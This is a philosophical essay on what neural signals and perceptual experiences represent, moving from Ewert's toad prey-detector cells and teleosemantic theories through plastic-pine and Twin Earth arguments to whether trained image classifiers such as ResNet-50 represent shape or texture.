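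| R3 | retina | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R4 | retina | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 | pretectal thalamus | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5.1 | optic tectum | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5.2 | optic tectum | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the experimenters had varied only the length of the worm, every type of cell would have looked like a prey detector. The cell types differed in their responses to the anti-worms, and only the T5.2 cells, in a region of the midbrain called the optic tectum, closely matched the behaviour for both kinds of shape. They matched it only slightly better than the R2 cells did, which is weak evidence when each curve covers only five lengths, but later experiments give better reasons to single out the T5.2 cells.

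Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes recordings from freely moving toads. When a worm entered a T5.2 cell's part of the visual field, the cell's firing rose steeply, and the toad turned shortly after the peak. An anti-worm triggered one or two impulses, and the toad sat still. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells made toads hunt with no prey in view.

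The selectivity seems to come from subtraction. T5.1 cells, which favour worms, excite the T5.2 cells, and TH3 cells, which favour anti-worms, inhibit them. Suppose a worm produces 10 units of excitation and 2 of inhibition, while an anti-worm produces 4 and 9. Only the worm produces more excitation than inhibition, so only the worm makes the T5.2 cell fire. Without the inhibition, the anti-worm would make it fire too. When Ewert's group destroyed the pretectal region that supplies this inhibition, both the T5.2 cells and the toads lost their preference for worms, and the toads tried to catch anything that moved.

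Two further findings show that the toad's turning can be a misleading readout. An inattentive toad ignores worms and anti-worms alike, yet its T5.2 cells still fire slightly more for the worm. Toads can also distinguish between worm-like patterns that all provoke hunting. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, describe tests with eight such patterns, in which a toad saw one pattern until it stopped responding and then saw another. For many pairs, switching from A to B revived the response but switching from B to A did not. An experimenter who tried only B to A would have recorded the substitution as undetected, even though the toad can tell the two patterns apart.

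### Food, fly or dark speck

Philosophers usually discuss a frog instead of a toad. In 1959 the physiologist Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues described bug detectors in the frog's retina and remarked that any small moving object could fool the animal. In the philosophers' version, the frog snaps at airgun pellets as readily as at flies.

The main theory of what the frog's signal means is *teleosemantics*, the view that a state's content depends on its biological function. On the usual account, a trait's function is whatever its ancestors did that caused natural selection to preserve it. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because hearts were preserved for pumping. A diseased heart still has that function even if it can no longer pump. Similarly, a signal can have the function of marking the presence of something even when that thing is absent. Teleosemantics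 therefore allows a signal to be wrong, which a theory based only on what causes the signal does not.

Supporters of the teleological theory disagree about what the frog's signal has the function of marking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes the rival answers. Ruth Millikan divides the frog into a producer of signals, the visual system, and a consumer, the machinery that launches the tongue. To find a signal's content, she asks what the consumer is for, and what had to be true of the world when ancestral consumers succeeded in the normal way. The tongue-launching machinery survived because it fed frogs, and it fed them when there was food in front of them. On her account, the signal therefore means that food is there at that moment, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food. An advantage of this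 argument is that it rules out the proximal stimulus as the content, since light and retinal images don't feed frogs. It also allows the signal to be unreliable, as long as food was there often enough for the machinery to survive.

One objection is that the argument makes the signal's content too specific. Ancestral frogs also needed the fly to be free of disease and no hungry crow to be nearby, so the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the signal could mean this only if the visual system were sensitive to signs of infection or crows, and no such signs accompany the fly. The reply is reasonable, but it makes content depend partly on what the visual system can detect, and an opponent may ask why the system's limits don't also rule out "food".

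Karen Neander argues that natural selection can preserve a visual system for responding to a property only if ancestral systems did respond to it. Frogs' eyes respond to size, darkness and movement. They have never responded to nutritional value, because a nutritious speck and a worthless one that look alike have the same effect on them. She concludes that the frog's signal means "something small, dark and moving". Such things were often nutritious, which explains why the response was useful, but nutritional value is not part of the signal's content. For the toad, the corresponding content is "worm-like", meaning elongated, of roughly the right size, and moving along its own length.

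A third answer is "fly". Manolo Martínez argues that the content should be the natural kind that explains why smallness, darkness, movement and nutritional value so often occur together. If so, a toad that snaps at a beetle makes a mistake even if the beetle is edible.

Neander's *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* compares how the candidate contents apply to Ewert's toads. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* (2018) adds the case of a red earthworm that tastes bad to toads but still activates their T5.2 cells.

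| What sets off the T5.2 cells | If they mean "food" | If they mean "worm-like" |
|---|---|---|
| An edible worm crawling past | correct | correct |
| A cardboard strip moving lengthwise | mistaken | correct |
| A distasteful red earthworm crawling past | mistaken | correct |
| A stunned cricket moved sideways, in a toad with brain damage | correct | mistaken |

The cells fire in all four cases, so their firing doesn't show which column is correct. If a toad snaps at cardboard that has replaced a worm, one theorist concludes that the toad has misrepresented the cardboard as food. Another concludes that the cells represent shape and movement rather than edibility, and that they represented the cardboard correctly. Further swaps would not favour either column.

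Jerry Fodor argued that evolutionary history cannot settle what the frog represents either. Suppose the flies are the only small, dark, moving things in the frog's pond. A frog that snaps at flies then eats exactly as well as one that snaps at small, dark, moving things, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. We can describe the mechanism's function either way, and if content depends on which description we choose, it is not a natural fact about the frog.

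Allen points out in *A Tale of Two Froggies* that frogs in real ponds must have snapped at some inedible things long before anyone made pellets. Some dark specks were not food, and a frog that wasted fewer snaps would have done better. But the difficulty remains, because being a dark speck and being food both helped to preserve the mechanism, which fed the frog by responding to dark specks. Millikan and Neander each have a principled way of choosing one link in this chain as the content, which answers Fodor's charge that teleosemantics must leave the content open. The choice between their principles has to rest on something other than the frog's history.

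### Testing a theory of content

In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte (2012) proposes testing theories of representation by whether the contents they assign fit our best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, rather than by intuitions about what frogs represent, as philosophers had often done. He argues that Millikan's theory fails this test because it leaves out properties the explanation needs (being small, dark and moving) and includes an unnecessary one (being frog food).

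Neander makes a similar argument from vision science, which explains how a brain extracts information from the pattern of light on the retina. On this approach, an animal must represent an object's visible features before it can represent invisible ones such as food value. An ecologist may need the concept of prey to describe the toad's place in a food web, but the description can be true even if the toad lacks that concept. A biologist can also explain how toads stay fed without assuming that they represent food as food, because toads need only recognise a visible pattern that edible animals often display.

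Scientific practice supports this argument less than one might expect. Ewert calls the T5.2 cells "prey-detectors" and rejects the name "worm detectors", because they respond preferentially but not exclusively to worm-like objects. But the property he measures is close to Neander's, even though he uses Millikan's word for it. He defines the prey category by the shapes that toads hunt in his experiments, so it includes a moving strip of cardboard.

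Collier argues that the test depends on what we want to explain. "Worm-like" explains how the circuit processes an image. To explain why the toad should lunge at what it sees, we have to mention prey, because lunging makes sense only if prey is there. Collier therefore assigns the cells both contents, so their response to the cardboard would correctly represent it as worm-like and mistakenly represent it as prey. This is a fair account of how people explain behaviour, but it creates a problem for substitution tests, because a single response would count as both right and wrong.

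Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, combines the two approaches differently. He requires the content of a signal between animals to be both a condition under which the receiver's response is useful and one of the normal causes of the sender's signaling. Allen's example of chicken alarm calls poses a difficulty for this proposal. Chickens give alarm calls about hawks only when other chickens are around to benefit, so the presence of companions is both a cause of the call and a condition of its usefulness. Yet ethologists take the call to mean only "avian predator present". Allen also doubts that frogs are a good test case for theories of content, because no scientific dispute depends on how to translate the signals in a frog's brain.

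Frances Egan raises a more basic objection in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*. She grants that Neander has won the argument with other teleosemanticists about the toad, but denies that function or content helps explain its behaviour. On her account, a scientist explains how toads recognise prey by finding the cells responsible and specifying exactly what makes them fire. Neither task requires knowledge of evolutionary history. Scientists could not say what T5.2 cells have the function of detecting until they had completed both tasks, and by then they would already have the explanation. Egan regards the claim that the cells represent worm-like things as a convenient gloss on their pattern of responses.

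Egan allows for mistakes, but defines them by the mathematical function that the theorist takes a device to compute. If that function is addition, and the device enters the state that stands for 99 when given 57 and 43, it has made an error, whatever its history.

Neander replies that if a gloss remained useful for explanation in the long run, it would be hard to distinguish from a truth. She adds that anyone who says content depends on explanatory aims must still account for those aims, which have contents of their own. Her first point does not answer Egan's claim that causal descriptions already provide the explanation. Egan's objection seems right about what Ewert's experiments establish, since the response curves, lesions and recordings would be just as informative if nobody had called the cells representations. A theorist does need content to say that the toad was wrong about the cardboard,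 and Egan agrees that talk of content adds this.

### Does training give a network a function?

Artificial networks have no biological ancestors, but most teleosemanticists do not insist on evolution, and some count learning as a source of functions. Justin Garson proposes that selection requires only that some things persist at the expense of others; they need not be copied. Training fits this looser definition fairly well, because it strengthens the connections that improve a network's answers and weakens those that make them worse. On Nicholas Shea's theory, functions can come from learning or from a designer.

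Fodor's problem has an exact counterpart in training. Suppose a network is trained to sort photographs from a grain store into "fly" and "no fly". Training adjusts it to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how badly its answers fit the labels. If the network gives the correct label a probability of p, a common choice for the loss on that photograph is −ln p. If every fly in the training photographs is a small dark speck, and nothing else in them is, a network that detects flies and a network that detects specks will give the same answers to every training photograph. Their losses will be equal, so training will not favor either one.

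An engineer, unlike natural selection, can deliberately add the missing case. Suppose there are 10,000 photographs and the speck detector gives each correct label a probability of 0.99, for a loss of about 0.01 per photograph. The engineer replaces one photograph with a picture of a pellet, labelled "no fly". The speck detector gives "fly" a probability of 0.99, so the correct label gets 0.01, and the loss on this photograph is about 4.6. The two networks now differ in training loss. But the speck detector's average loss rises by less than 5%, so the pressure to change is weak, and the finished network may still respond to specks.

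Whether the network's response to the pellet is a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. One possible standard is the meaning of the label. The people who wrote "fly" meant flies, so the output "fly" is false of a pellet. The loss gives a slightly different standard, because it compares the network's outputs only with the labels on file. If a worker mislabels a raisin as "fly", a network that outputs "fly" gets a lower loss than one that identifies the raisin correctly. Taken strictly, the network's function would be to predict what the labellers wrote. Later use gives a third standard. A customer who installed the network to find specks of dirt on a scanner's glass would be happy for it to respond to pellets.

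Word embeddings separate training from later use even more clearly. An embedding is a list of numbers assigned to a word, often produced by training a small network to predict a word from its neighbours. The loss depends only on how well the network predicts words. Engineers may later use the same numbers to sort film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. If the loss determines the numbers' function, they represent which words occur together, but if later use determines it, they can come to represent praise even though the numbers themselves stay the same.

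The label is the best of these standards for a classifier's final answer, because engineers treat a mismatch with a correct label as a fault and try to fix it. The label is much less helpful for a hidden unit, which has no label of its own and may contribute to many different answers.

Millikan's theory could apply to a hidden unit if training had adapted the later layers to use its signal. The unit would then represent whatever had to be true of the photographs for those layers to succeed. If success means matching correct labels, the photograph had to show a fly, so a unit that responds to a pellet misrepresents it. For Neander's theory to apply, training must have preserved the unit for responding to some property that actually affects it. If only size and darkness affect it, the unit means "small dark speck" and represents the pellet correctly. To exclude contents that are too proximal,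 her theory also requires that the network came to respond to dark pixels as a means of responding to dark things, and not the other way round. That requirement is plausibly met when people wrote the labels to describe the things in the photographs.

### What a system would learn from its errors

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, bases the standard of correctness on what a system is on course to learn. Some systems predict their next sensory input, detect when the prediction fails, and revise their internal states. On Buckner's theory, such a state represents the property in the environment that it would probably track better if this process revised it.

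Buckner's daughter, aged three, saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. Buckner concludes that her concept already meant "cat" and that she misapplied it, because children who make this error soon learn to tell cats from tigers. If her concept were judged by what she could distinguish at the time, it might cover both animals, and she would have made no mistake. The theory requires only that she notice that something she expected of a cat did not happen, not that she know where her learning will lead.

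Fodor observed that frogs are "prepared to go on going for bee-bees forever", whereas a person who swats at a speck can discover the mistake. On Buckner's account, if frogs cannot learn from snapping at pellets, they lack this kind of content, though they may have a simpler kind that comes from evolution.

This description of the frog fits Ewert's toads less well. They stop responding to a particular pattern after repeated exposure, which Wang and Ewert suggest may save them from chasing leaves in the wind. However, repetition alone could cause this, without the toad detecting any error. Toads that learn to associate a human hand with food become less selective about what they hunt, so learning can also lead them to hunt things that aren't "worm-like", in Neander's term. Applying Buckner's theory would require testing whether a toad that gets cardboard and worms in turn, with their different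 consequences, learns to tell them apart.

An experiment with ravens shows how such a test can work. Ravens hide food and guard it more carefully when another raven is watching. Sceptics had argued that ravens respond only to the other bird's visible gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) first taught ravens to look through a peephole and steal food that they had seen an experimenter hide. The ravens then hid food beside an open peephole while recorded sounds of another raven played behind it. They guarded the food as if a competitor could see them, although no gaze was visible and they had never hidden food near a peephole before. In Buckner's view, the ravens had represented seeing all along, because they could extend the representation to a new sign that another bird could see them.

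Most image classifiers do not meet Buckner's condition. They are trained on labels that people supply, and Buckner excludes this kind of learning because the labellers have already decided what counts as a mistake. Retraining a speck detector on labelled pellets would therefore be a poor test of what it represented before. With enough examples, an engineer could teach it either to separate flies from pellets or to group them together, so the result would mostly reflect the engineer's choice of labels. And once engineers freeze the weights, as they usually do before deploying a classifier, it stops learning.

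A better candidate would be a camera system that predicts its own next image and keeps learning. Suppose it responds to a pellet as it does to a fly and predicts that the pellet will take off, but the pellet stays still. If such failures reliably lead the system to distinguish flies from pellets, then on Buckner's theory its state already meant "fly", and its first response to the pellet was an error. If it keeps predicting that pellets will take off however often they stay still, the state never meant "fly".

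## Plastic pines and Twin Earth

A cardboard strip looks different enough from a worm that an animal with better eyesight might leave it alone. Philosophers of perception have considered swaps that nobody could detect by looking. Suppose someone replaces every pine in a forest with a plastic tree that looks exactly the same, and a forester who knows pines well then walks through and notices nothing. Does this show that the forester's vision only ever represented the trees as having certain colours and shapes, and not as pines?

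The forester's belief that the trees are pines is now false. The dispute is about whether the forester's visual experience also presents them as pines. On the *sparse view*, experience presents only "low-level" properties such as colour, shape, size and motion, and the forester judges from these that the trees are pines. On the *rich view*, experience also presents some "high-level" properties, such as being a pine or being sad. Logue explains in *Visual Experience of Natural Kind Properties* that "low-level" and "high-level" are only shorthand for properties that nearly everyone accepts as visible and properties whose visibility is disputed.

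The main argument against the rich view adds a second viewer, who has always lived among the look-alikes. This kind of thought experiment comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Putnam, Tyler Burge and others used such cases to argue for *externalism*, the view that what our thoughts are about depends partly on our surroundings. Critics of the rich view use similar cases to argue that experience does not present kinds.

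Başoğlu (2026), in *Appearance-Profile Fixation and Twin-Earth Arguments against High-Levelism*, reconstructs the argument from an example by Tim Bayne, who defends the rich view. On this Twin Earth, built environments look at a glance the way natural ones look on Earth, and the other way round. Someone on Earth looks at a natural scene while an equally skilled counterpart on Twin Earth looks at a built one. There are three premises, in which *phenomenal character* means what an experience is like for the person who has it:

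1. **Phenomenal pairing:** the two experiences have the same phenomenal character, at least as regards the type of scene.
2. **From character to content:** experiences with the same phenomenal character represent the same properties.
3. **No error:** neither person is misperceiving.

If the experience on Earth represents the scene as natural, then by the first two premises the counterpart's experience does too. But the counterpart is looking at a built scene and would be misperceiving it, which the third premise rules out. The same reasoning shows that neither experience represents its scene as built. So the two experiences can represent only the look that the scenes share. The same argument applies to pines and plastic trees.

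### Do the two experiences match?

Başoğlu rejects the first premise. In the story, we learn only that the two scenes look alike at a glance. To conclude that the experiences match, a critic needs a further principle, and Başoğlu's candidate is *Appearance-Profile Fixation*. An appearance profile is a coarse summary of an image that vision scientists use to explain how people classify a scene in an instant. It includes, for example, how open the scene is and which orientations dominate. According to the principle, two experiences that match in appearance profile also match in phenomenal character with respect to the type of scene.

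Başoğlu considers two alternatives. One is that the low-level part of an experience always determines the high-level part. This is too strong, because an entomologist may see a stag beetle in the same patch of forest where a pine expert sees a pine. The other is that viewers in the same internal state have the same experience. Başoğlu considers this too weak to support the premise, because Bayne does not say that the two viewers in the story are in the same internal state.

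Another version of the plastic pines is used to argue against Appearance-Profile Fixation. A tree expert hears about the replacement and, with practice, learns to see the trees as fakes, though their appearance profile is the same as that of real pines. If experience presents kinds, the expert's experience must have changed, because natural kinds and artefacts follow different rules. The same thing cannot look to be both a pine and a cedar, but it can look to be both a decoration and a gift. Başoğlu adds pictures that people can see in two ways, such as the outline that can look like a vase or two faces. Başoğlu acknowledges that these examples count against the principle only for someone who already accepts that experience presents kinds.

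In all of these examples, something changes in the viewer. The expert has learned something, and the person looking at the vase has reorganised the picture. These examples do not show that two viewers in the same internal state could have different experiences, so a critic can use the weaker principle instead and choose a case that fits it.

Brogaard (2012), in *Do we perceive natural kind properties?*, gives such a case with a single viewer. Someone looking at a tiger could have had an experience with the same phenomenal character by looking at a cleverly painted lion. If the same light reaches the same eyes and the brain is in the same state, the two experiences will match unless phenomenal character depends on something outside the body. The same is true for the forester who doesn't know about the replacement.

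Başoğlu is therefore right that the pairing premise needs support, but it doesn't have to come from appearance profiles. The claim that phenomenal character depends only on the viewer's internal state is enough. Many philosophers accept this claim, but naive realists reject it because they hold that the objects a person sees are part of the experience.

### Can one kind of experience have two contents?

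Bayne and Susanna Siegel, the best-known defender of the rich view, deny the second premise. They accept that two people's experiences can have the same phenomenal character even though one represents pines and the other represents a look-alike.

To explain how this could work, Bayne (2009) suggests in *Perception and the Reach of Phenomenal Content* that an experience may represent a property by way of a "mode of presentation", a notion from the logician Gottlob Frege. Roughly, the mode might be "whatever property normally causes experiences like this one". Viewers in the two forests share this mode, but it picks out pines for one and plastic trees for the other, just as "the capital of this country" picks out different cities in different places. On the first morning, pines are still the normal cause of the forester's experiences, so the forester misperceives the plastic trees. After several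 decades, plastic trees may have become the normal cause, and the content would then have changed without the forester noticing.

Brogaard defends a version of the second premise. She holds that if an experience with a certain phenomenal character makes one person conscious of a property, it must do so for anyone who has such an experience. She supports this by imagining a first human being who suffers an illusion. This person is conscious of the property that things seem to have, even though the experience is inaccurate and has no evolutionary history behind it. If seeing a tiger made someone conscious of the property of being a tiger, then seeing the painted lion would too, because it produces the same kind of experience. Brogaard thinks it would not, and concludes that seeing a tiger does not either.

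This argument has a gap. If illusions can make people conscious of properties that are not there, the painted lion may give its viewer an illusion of a tiger and so be no exception to her principle. To close the gap, she needs a viewer who grew up among the look-alikes and has no illusion. Her example of the first human being also begs the question against theories that fix content by function, since many of them imply that the states of a creature with no history would have no content.

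Prinz makes a better objection in *Siegel's get rich quick scheme* (2012). Prinz accepts that visual experience can represent kinds. For example, the experience of stripes comes to represent tigers because we learn to use it to detect them. But Prinz denies that this changes what the experience is like. If someone moved to Twin Earth and their pine experiences gradually came to represent twin pines, they would notice no difference. So the change in experience when a person learns to recognise pines must be one that people on both planets share, such as a sharper impression of how the trees look.

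Logue describes an argument by Richard Price that reaches a similar conclusion. Oscar learns to recognise tomatoes on Earth, and Twin Oscar learns to recognise a fruit that looks the same but has a different chemistry. Their experiences match both before and after they learn, so learning has made the same difference to both. It would be arbitrary to identify that difference with seeing something as a tomato rather than as a twin tomato. Logue replies that a defender of the rich view can explain each man's change separately, by saying that Oscar comes to experience tomatoes and his twin comes to experience twin tomatoes. This is consistent, but it makes the matching change in experience look like a coincidence. It is simpler to explain the change by what the two men have in common.

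Prinz and Price have the stronger argument about what makes a difference to experience. But on Prinz's own position, an unnoticed swap doesn't show that vision fails to represent pines. The forester's visual states could represent pines because the forester uses them to find pines, and they could still represent pines when the trees are plastic.

### Is anyone mistaken?

The third premise is much more plausible for someone who grew up in the plastic forest than for the forester. The forester learned to recognise pines among real ones, so it is natural to say that the plastic trees look to him like something they are not. Someone who has always lived among plastic trees has as good a claim to see them correctly as the forester had with real pines. Raleigh (2022), in *Perceptual Content, Phenomenal Contrasts and Externalism*, finds no plausible basis for saying that only one member of such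 a pair is right. Swapping the forester's trees overnight therefore supports "misrepresented" at least as well as "not represented". The argument for "not represented" depends on the person who has always lived among plastic trees.

Some people resist calling even the forester's experience mistaken. Logue illustrates their reasoning with a plastic banana, which looks yellow and crescent-shaped, and is. An experience that gets the color and shape right does not seem to be an illusion, and the error seems to lie in the belief that the thing is a banana. Logue is not convinced, because this intuition may come from philosophical training. Siegel also objects that we should decide what experience represents before we decide which experiences are illusions.

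Bayne adds that look-alikes alone prove little. People can mistake blue things for green ones, or a figure with 17 sides for one with 19, but that is no reason to think vision fails to represent colour or shape.

### Learning, adaptation and brain damage

If look-alikes cannot show what experience represents, another test is needed. The three main proposals all keep the object the same and change the viewer.

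Siegel's method of *phenomenal contrast* compares a person's experiences before and after learning. In her example, someone who has never seen a pine takes a job cutting down all the pines in a mixed grove. A colleague points them out at first, but after some weeks the newcomer can spot them immediately. Siegel argues in four steps:

1. Looking at a pine is now different for this person from how it was at the start.
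2. The difference lies in visual experience, and not only in mood or thought.
3. It comes from a difference in the properties that the experience represents.
4. The best explanation is that the later experience represents the tree as a pine, and the earlier one did not.

The main objection is that learning also changes how people direct their attention. Price suggests that an expert attends more to the features that distinguish pines, which could alter the experience without adding a new property to it. Prinz adds that experts may imagine the smell of a pine or hear the word in their heads. *Recent issues in high-level perception* (Helton, 2016) describes a reply based on high-jumping. Even if a person attends to the exact centre of a bar both before and after training, the bar may look different once they can jump it. This weakens the explanation from attention, but Prinz could reply that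 a trained jumper may also imagine the jump.

Raleigh raises a different problem, which remains even if attention and imagery explain nothing. Suppose a person on Earth becomes an expert on elms, while an internal duplicate on Twin Earth becomes an expert on "schmelms", trees that look the same but have different DNA. The two undergo the same internal changes. If phenomenal character depends only on what is inside the body, their experiences also change in the same way, and that change cannot depend on whether they represent elms or schmelms. Anyone who attributes the change to representing elms in particular must accept that surroundings help determine what experience is like. Raleigh is sympathetic to that view but points out that few philosophers hold it and that those who use the contrast method have not acknowledged that their explanation requires it.

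One possible reply is that the expert's experience represents a more general property that elms and schmelms share, such as looking like an elm. Siegel allows for something like this. In the plastic forest, the forester's experience would then represent the trees as looking like pines, which they do, so it would be accurate.

A second criterion is *adaptation*. After someone looks at a masculine face for a while, the next face seems more feminine than it otherwise would. Colour and other low-level properties produce similar aftereffects. Ned Block argues that thoughts are unlikely to adapt in this way, so the effect suggests that people see faces as masculine or feminine. Helton cites experiments in which looking at "feminine" objects such as lipsticks made faces appear more masculine, so the effect does not seem to come entirely from simple features of the image.

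Helton objects that thoughts can adapt too. After spending a long time reading a list of enormous mansions, someone who turns to a list of medium-sized houses may think "what small houses!" The reader's standard for size has shifted, although they have seen only words and numbers. Block could reply that some visual aftereffects occur when people are not aware of the first picture, and that unconscious thoughts are unlikely to influence conscious ones. Helton answers with a study of hiring decisions in which people favoured male candidates for a job at a construction company but cited other qualities as their reasons. One explanation is that an unconscious thought about men shaped their conscious opinions of the candidates.

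Brain damage provides the third criterion. People with *associative agnosia* can see shapes but cannot recognise what kind of thing they are looking at. Bayne cites a patient who described a stethoscope as "a long cord with a round thing at the end" and wondered if it was a watch. He made excellent copies of drawings that he could not name, and he recognised objects at once by touch. Bayne infers that the patient's visual experience had lost something other than colour or shape. What he lost cannot have been only a belief either. When a doctor told him that an object was a pipe, he said that he saw it now and could point to its stem and bowl. But when the doctor suggested that it might not be a pipe, he was ready to accept that too. He did not waver about objects he had touched or heard.

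Brogaard replies that the patient may have lost an unconscious stage of visual processing, which in a healthy visual system could classify objects without the classification entering experience. Bayne calls it extremely plausible that the patient's experience had changed, but the tests measured what he could name, copy and match, not what seeing was like for him. The tests are better evidence that recognition is part of visual processing than that kinds are part of experience.

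Adaptation and agnosia share the limit that Raleigh found in the contrast method. Presumably a plastic pine would produce the same aftereffects as a real one, and a patient who could not recognise pines would not recognise plastic ones either. These tests may show whether vision includes a category that pines fall under, but they cannot show whether plastic pines fall under it too. Voltolini (2026), in *The necessary and jointly sufficient conditions for a higher level property*, finds that nobody has yet given a satisfactory criterion for which high-level properties people can perceive. Logue suggests, as a last resort, that there may be no fact of the matter, because the boundary between experience and belief may not be sharp enough.

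### One ball for another

Some swaps change which particular object is in view but not what kind of object it is. Suppose someone replaces a tennis ball with an exact duplicate while the viewer blinks. According to Raleigh, David Chalmers and Jeff Speaks allow that an experience may represent a particular ball, but they conclude that the ball's identity contributes nothing to what the experience is like, because a duplicate would look the same.

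The philosopher Susanna Schellenberg gives particular objects a larger role. She holds that seeing something means using a capacity to single out objects and their properties. A viewer uses the same capacity on both balls, which explains why the two experiences are alike. But the content of each experience includes the ball the viewer singled out, so the contents differ.

In the example of the red fish in the mirror, suppose a second red fish is behind the mirror, exactly where the reflected one appears to be. "There is a red fish there" is then true, but the viewer is still wrong about the location of the fish they are seeing. To explain that mistake, the content of the experience has to concern a particular fish. Someone might say that both experiences of a yellow ball represent only that there is a yellow ball ahead, but content of that general kind would leave the viewer's mistake about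 the fish unexplained.

If Schellenberg is right, an undetected swap can change what an experience represents without making it inaccurate. The second experience correctly represents the second ball as yellow and round. The viewer's only mistake is taking it to be the first ball.

### Identical pixels

Suppose a camera photographs the real forest and then the plastic one, and produces the same pixel values both times. A *deterministic* artificial network, which does the same calculation every time, must then give the same result in every layer for both photographs, as with the striped circle printed on plastic instead of paper.

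This is true whatever the weights are. An excellent tree classifier will not detect the swap, and neither will an untrained network or one that answers "pine" to every picture. The result therefore cannot favour one description of a network over another, as Bayes' rule makes clear. Write R for "the network represents pines" and N for "nothing changed":

odds of R after the test = odds of R before the test × P(N | R) / P(N | not R)

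Both probabilities on the right are 1, so the odds stay where they were. Someone who thought it equally likely that the network did or did not represent pines should still think so after a thousand such swaps. (If a network adds random noise to its calculations, its results may vary, but each result is equally probable for the two forests. A network with a memory must also start from the same state both times.)

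If such a swap did rule out content, the network could represent very little. A tree twice as tall and twice as far away can fill the same pixels, so the network could not represent height or distance. A good enough flat photograph in front of the lens could replace the whole forest, so the network could not represent solid objects either. It could represent only what the pixels guarantee, which is roughly the pattern of light that reached the camera. Bayne makes a similar point about people. Cracks in some possible worlds could look exactly as shadows look to us, but it does not follow that we never see anything as a shadow.

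A network can also carry information about pines even if it cannot detect when they are swapped for plastic ones. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show real pines and half show oaks, and a unit switches on for exactly the pines. The unit carries one bit of information about whether a photograph shows a real pine. If plastic trees replace half of the pines, with no change to any pixel, the unit carries only about 0.31 bits. If they replace all the pines, it carries none, because there is no uncertainty left about whether a photograph shows a real pine. The swaps change how well the unit's response matches the presence of real pines, without changing its response to any photograph.

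Twin Earth has a counterpart in training as well. Two networks could start with the same weights, with one trained on photographs of real pines and the other on photographs of plastic pines that match pixel for pixel. If the labels and the order of training are also the same, the networks will finish with identical weights. According to many theories that fix content by function, the first may still represent pines and the second plastic trees, and each would misrepresent the trees in the other's photographs. No probe or intervention on their activations could tell the networks apart. To learn which is which, a researcher would have to find out where the photographs came from.

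In practice, a plastic tree will seldom produce exactly the same pixels as a pine. If the network gives the same answer for both trees despite different pixels, the experimenter has learned something about the network. When the pixels are identical, the result shows only that the camera could not distinguish the trees.

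## A cat's outline with an elephant's skin

A photograph of a cat and a version of it covered in elephant skin differ in almost every pixel, so this swap, unlike the plastic pines, changes the network's input. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave both pictures to ResNet-50. Its top prediction was "tabby cat" for the photograph, with a probability of 71%, and "Indian elephant" for the altered picture, with 64%. No kind of cat was among the next two predictions for the altered picture, though people usually call such a picture a cat.

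The altered picture is a *cue-conflict image*, which combines the shape of one category with the texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, are strongly biased towards texture. They also described ResNet-50 as having learned a "texture-based representation". That claim is about the inside of the network, but their experiment measured only its answers.

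### Building and testing the images

The researchers began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals these were patches of skin or fur. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so its "texture" was a picture crowded with bottles. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

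They then combined the two sets by *style transfer*, which adjusts an image's pixels until it resembles the object photograph in where each visual feature appears, and the texture picture in which features tend to occur together, regardless of position. The method uses a trained network to measure both kinds of resemblance. They made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. The two categories were the same in 80 of these, which left 1,200 images with conflicting shape and texture categories.

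Ten people classified the images. They saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. They were asked which object they saw and told there was no right answer. Four convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, classified the same images. The table leaves out answers that matched neither category.

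| Who classified | Answers that followed shape | Answers that followed texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The experimenters told another ten people to ignore shape and go by texture. These people still leaned substantially towards shape, so how people understood the question does not fully explain the human result.

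The networks' preference depends heavily on their training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. The share of its answers that followed shape rose from 22% to 81%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a less drastic way to shift the preference. Standard training uses random crops, some as small as 8% of the photograph, which often cut through an object's outline. With larger crops, added noise, blur and colour distortion, and longer training, ResNet-50 gave shape-based answers 62% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 77% to 71%.

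### A score that ignores the other answers

The percentages for shape in the table are the networks' *shape-bias* scores:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 cue-conflict images, and 150 of its answers follow shape, 350 follow texture and 500 follow neither. Its score is 150 / (150 + 350), or 30%, which leaves out half of its answers. A second network with 300 shape answers and 700 texture answers also scores 30%, although it recognises each cue twice as often.

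In tests by Hermann and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of images and the texture in 48.4%. Its score was 19.5%, which is the share of shape answers among those that matched either the shape or the texture. The score leaves out the remaining 40% of its answers, which matched neither.

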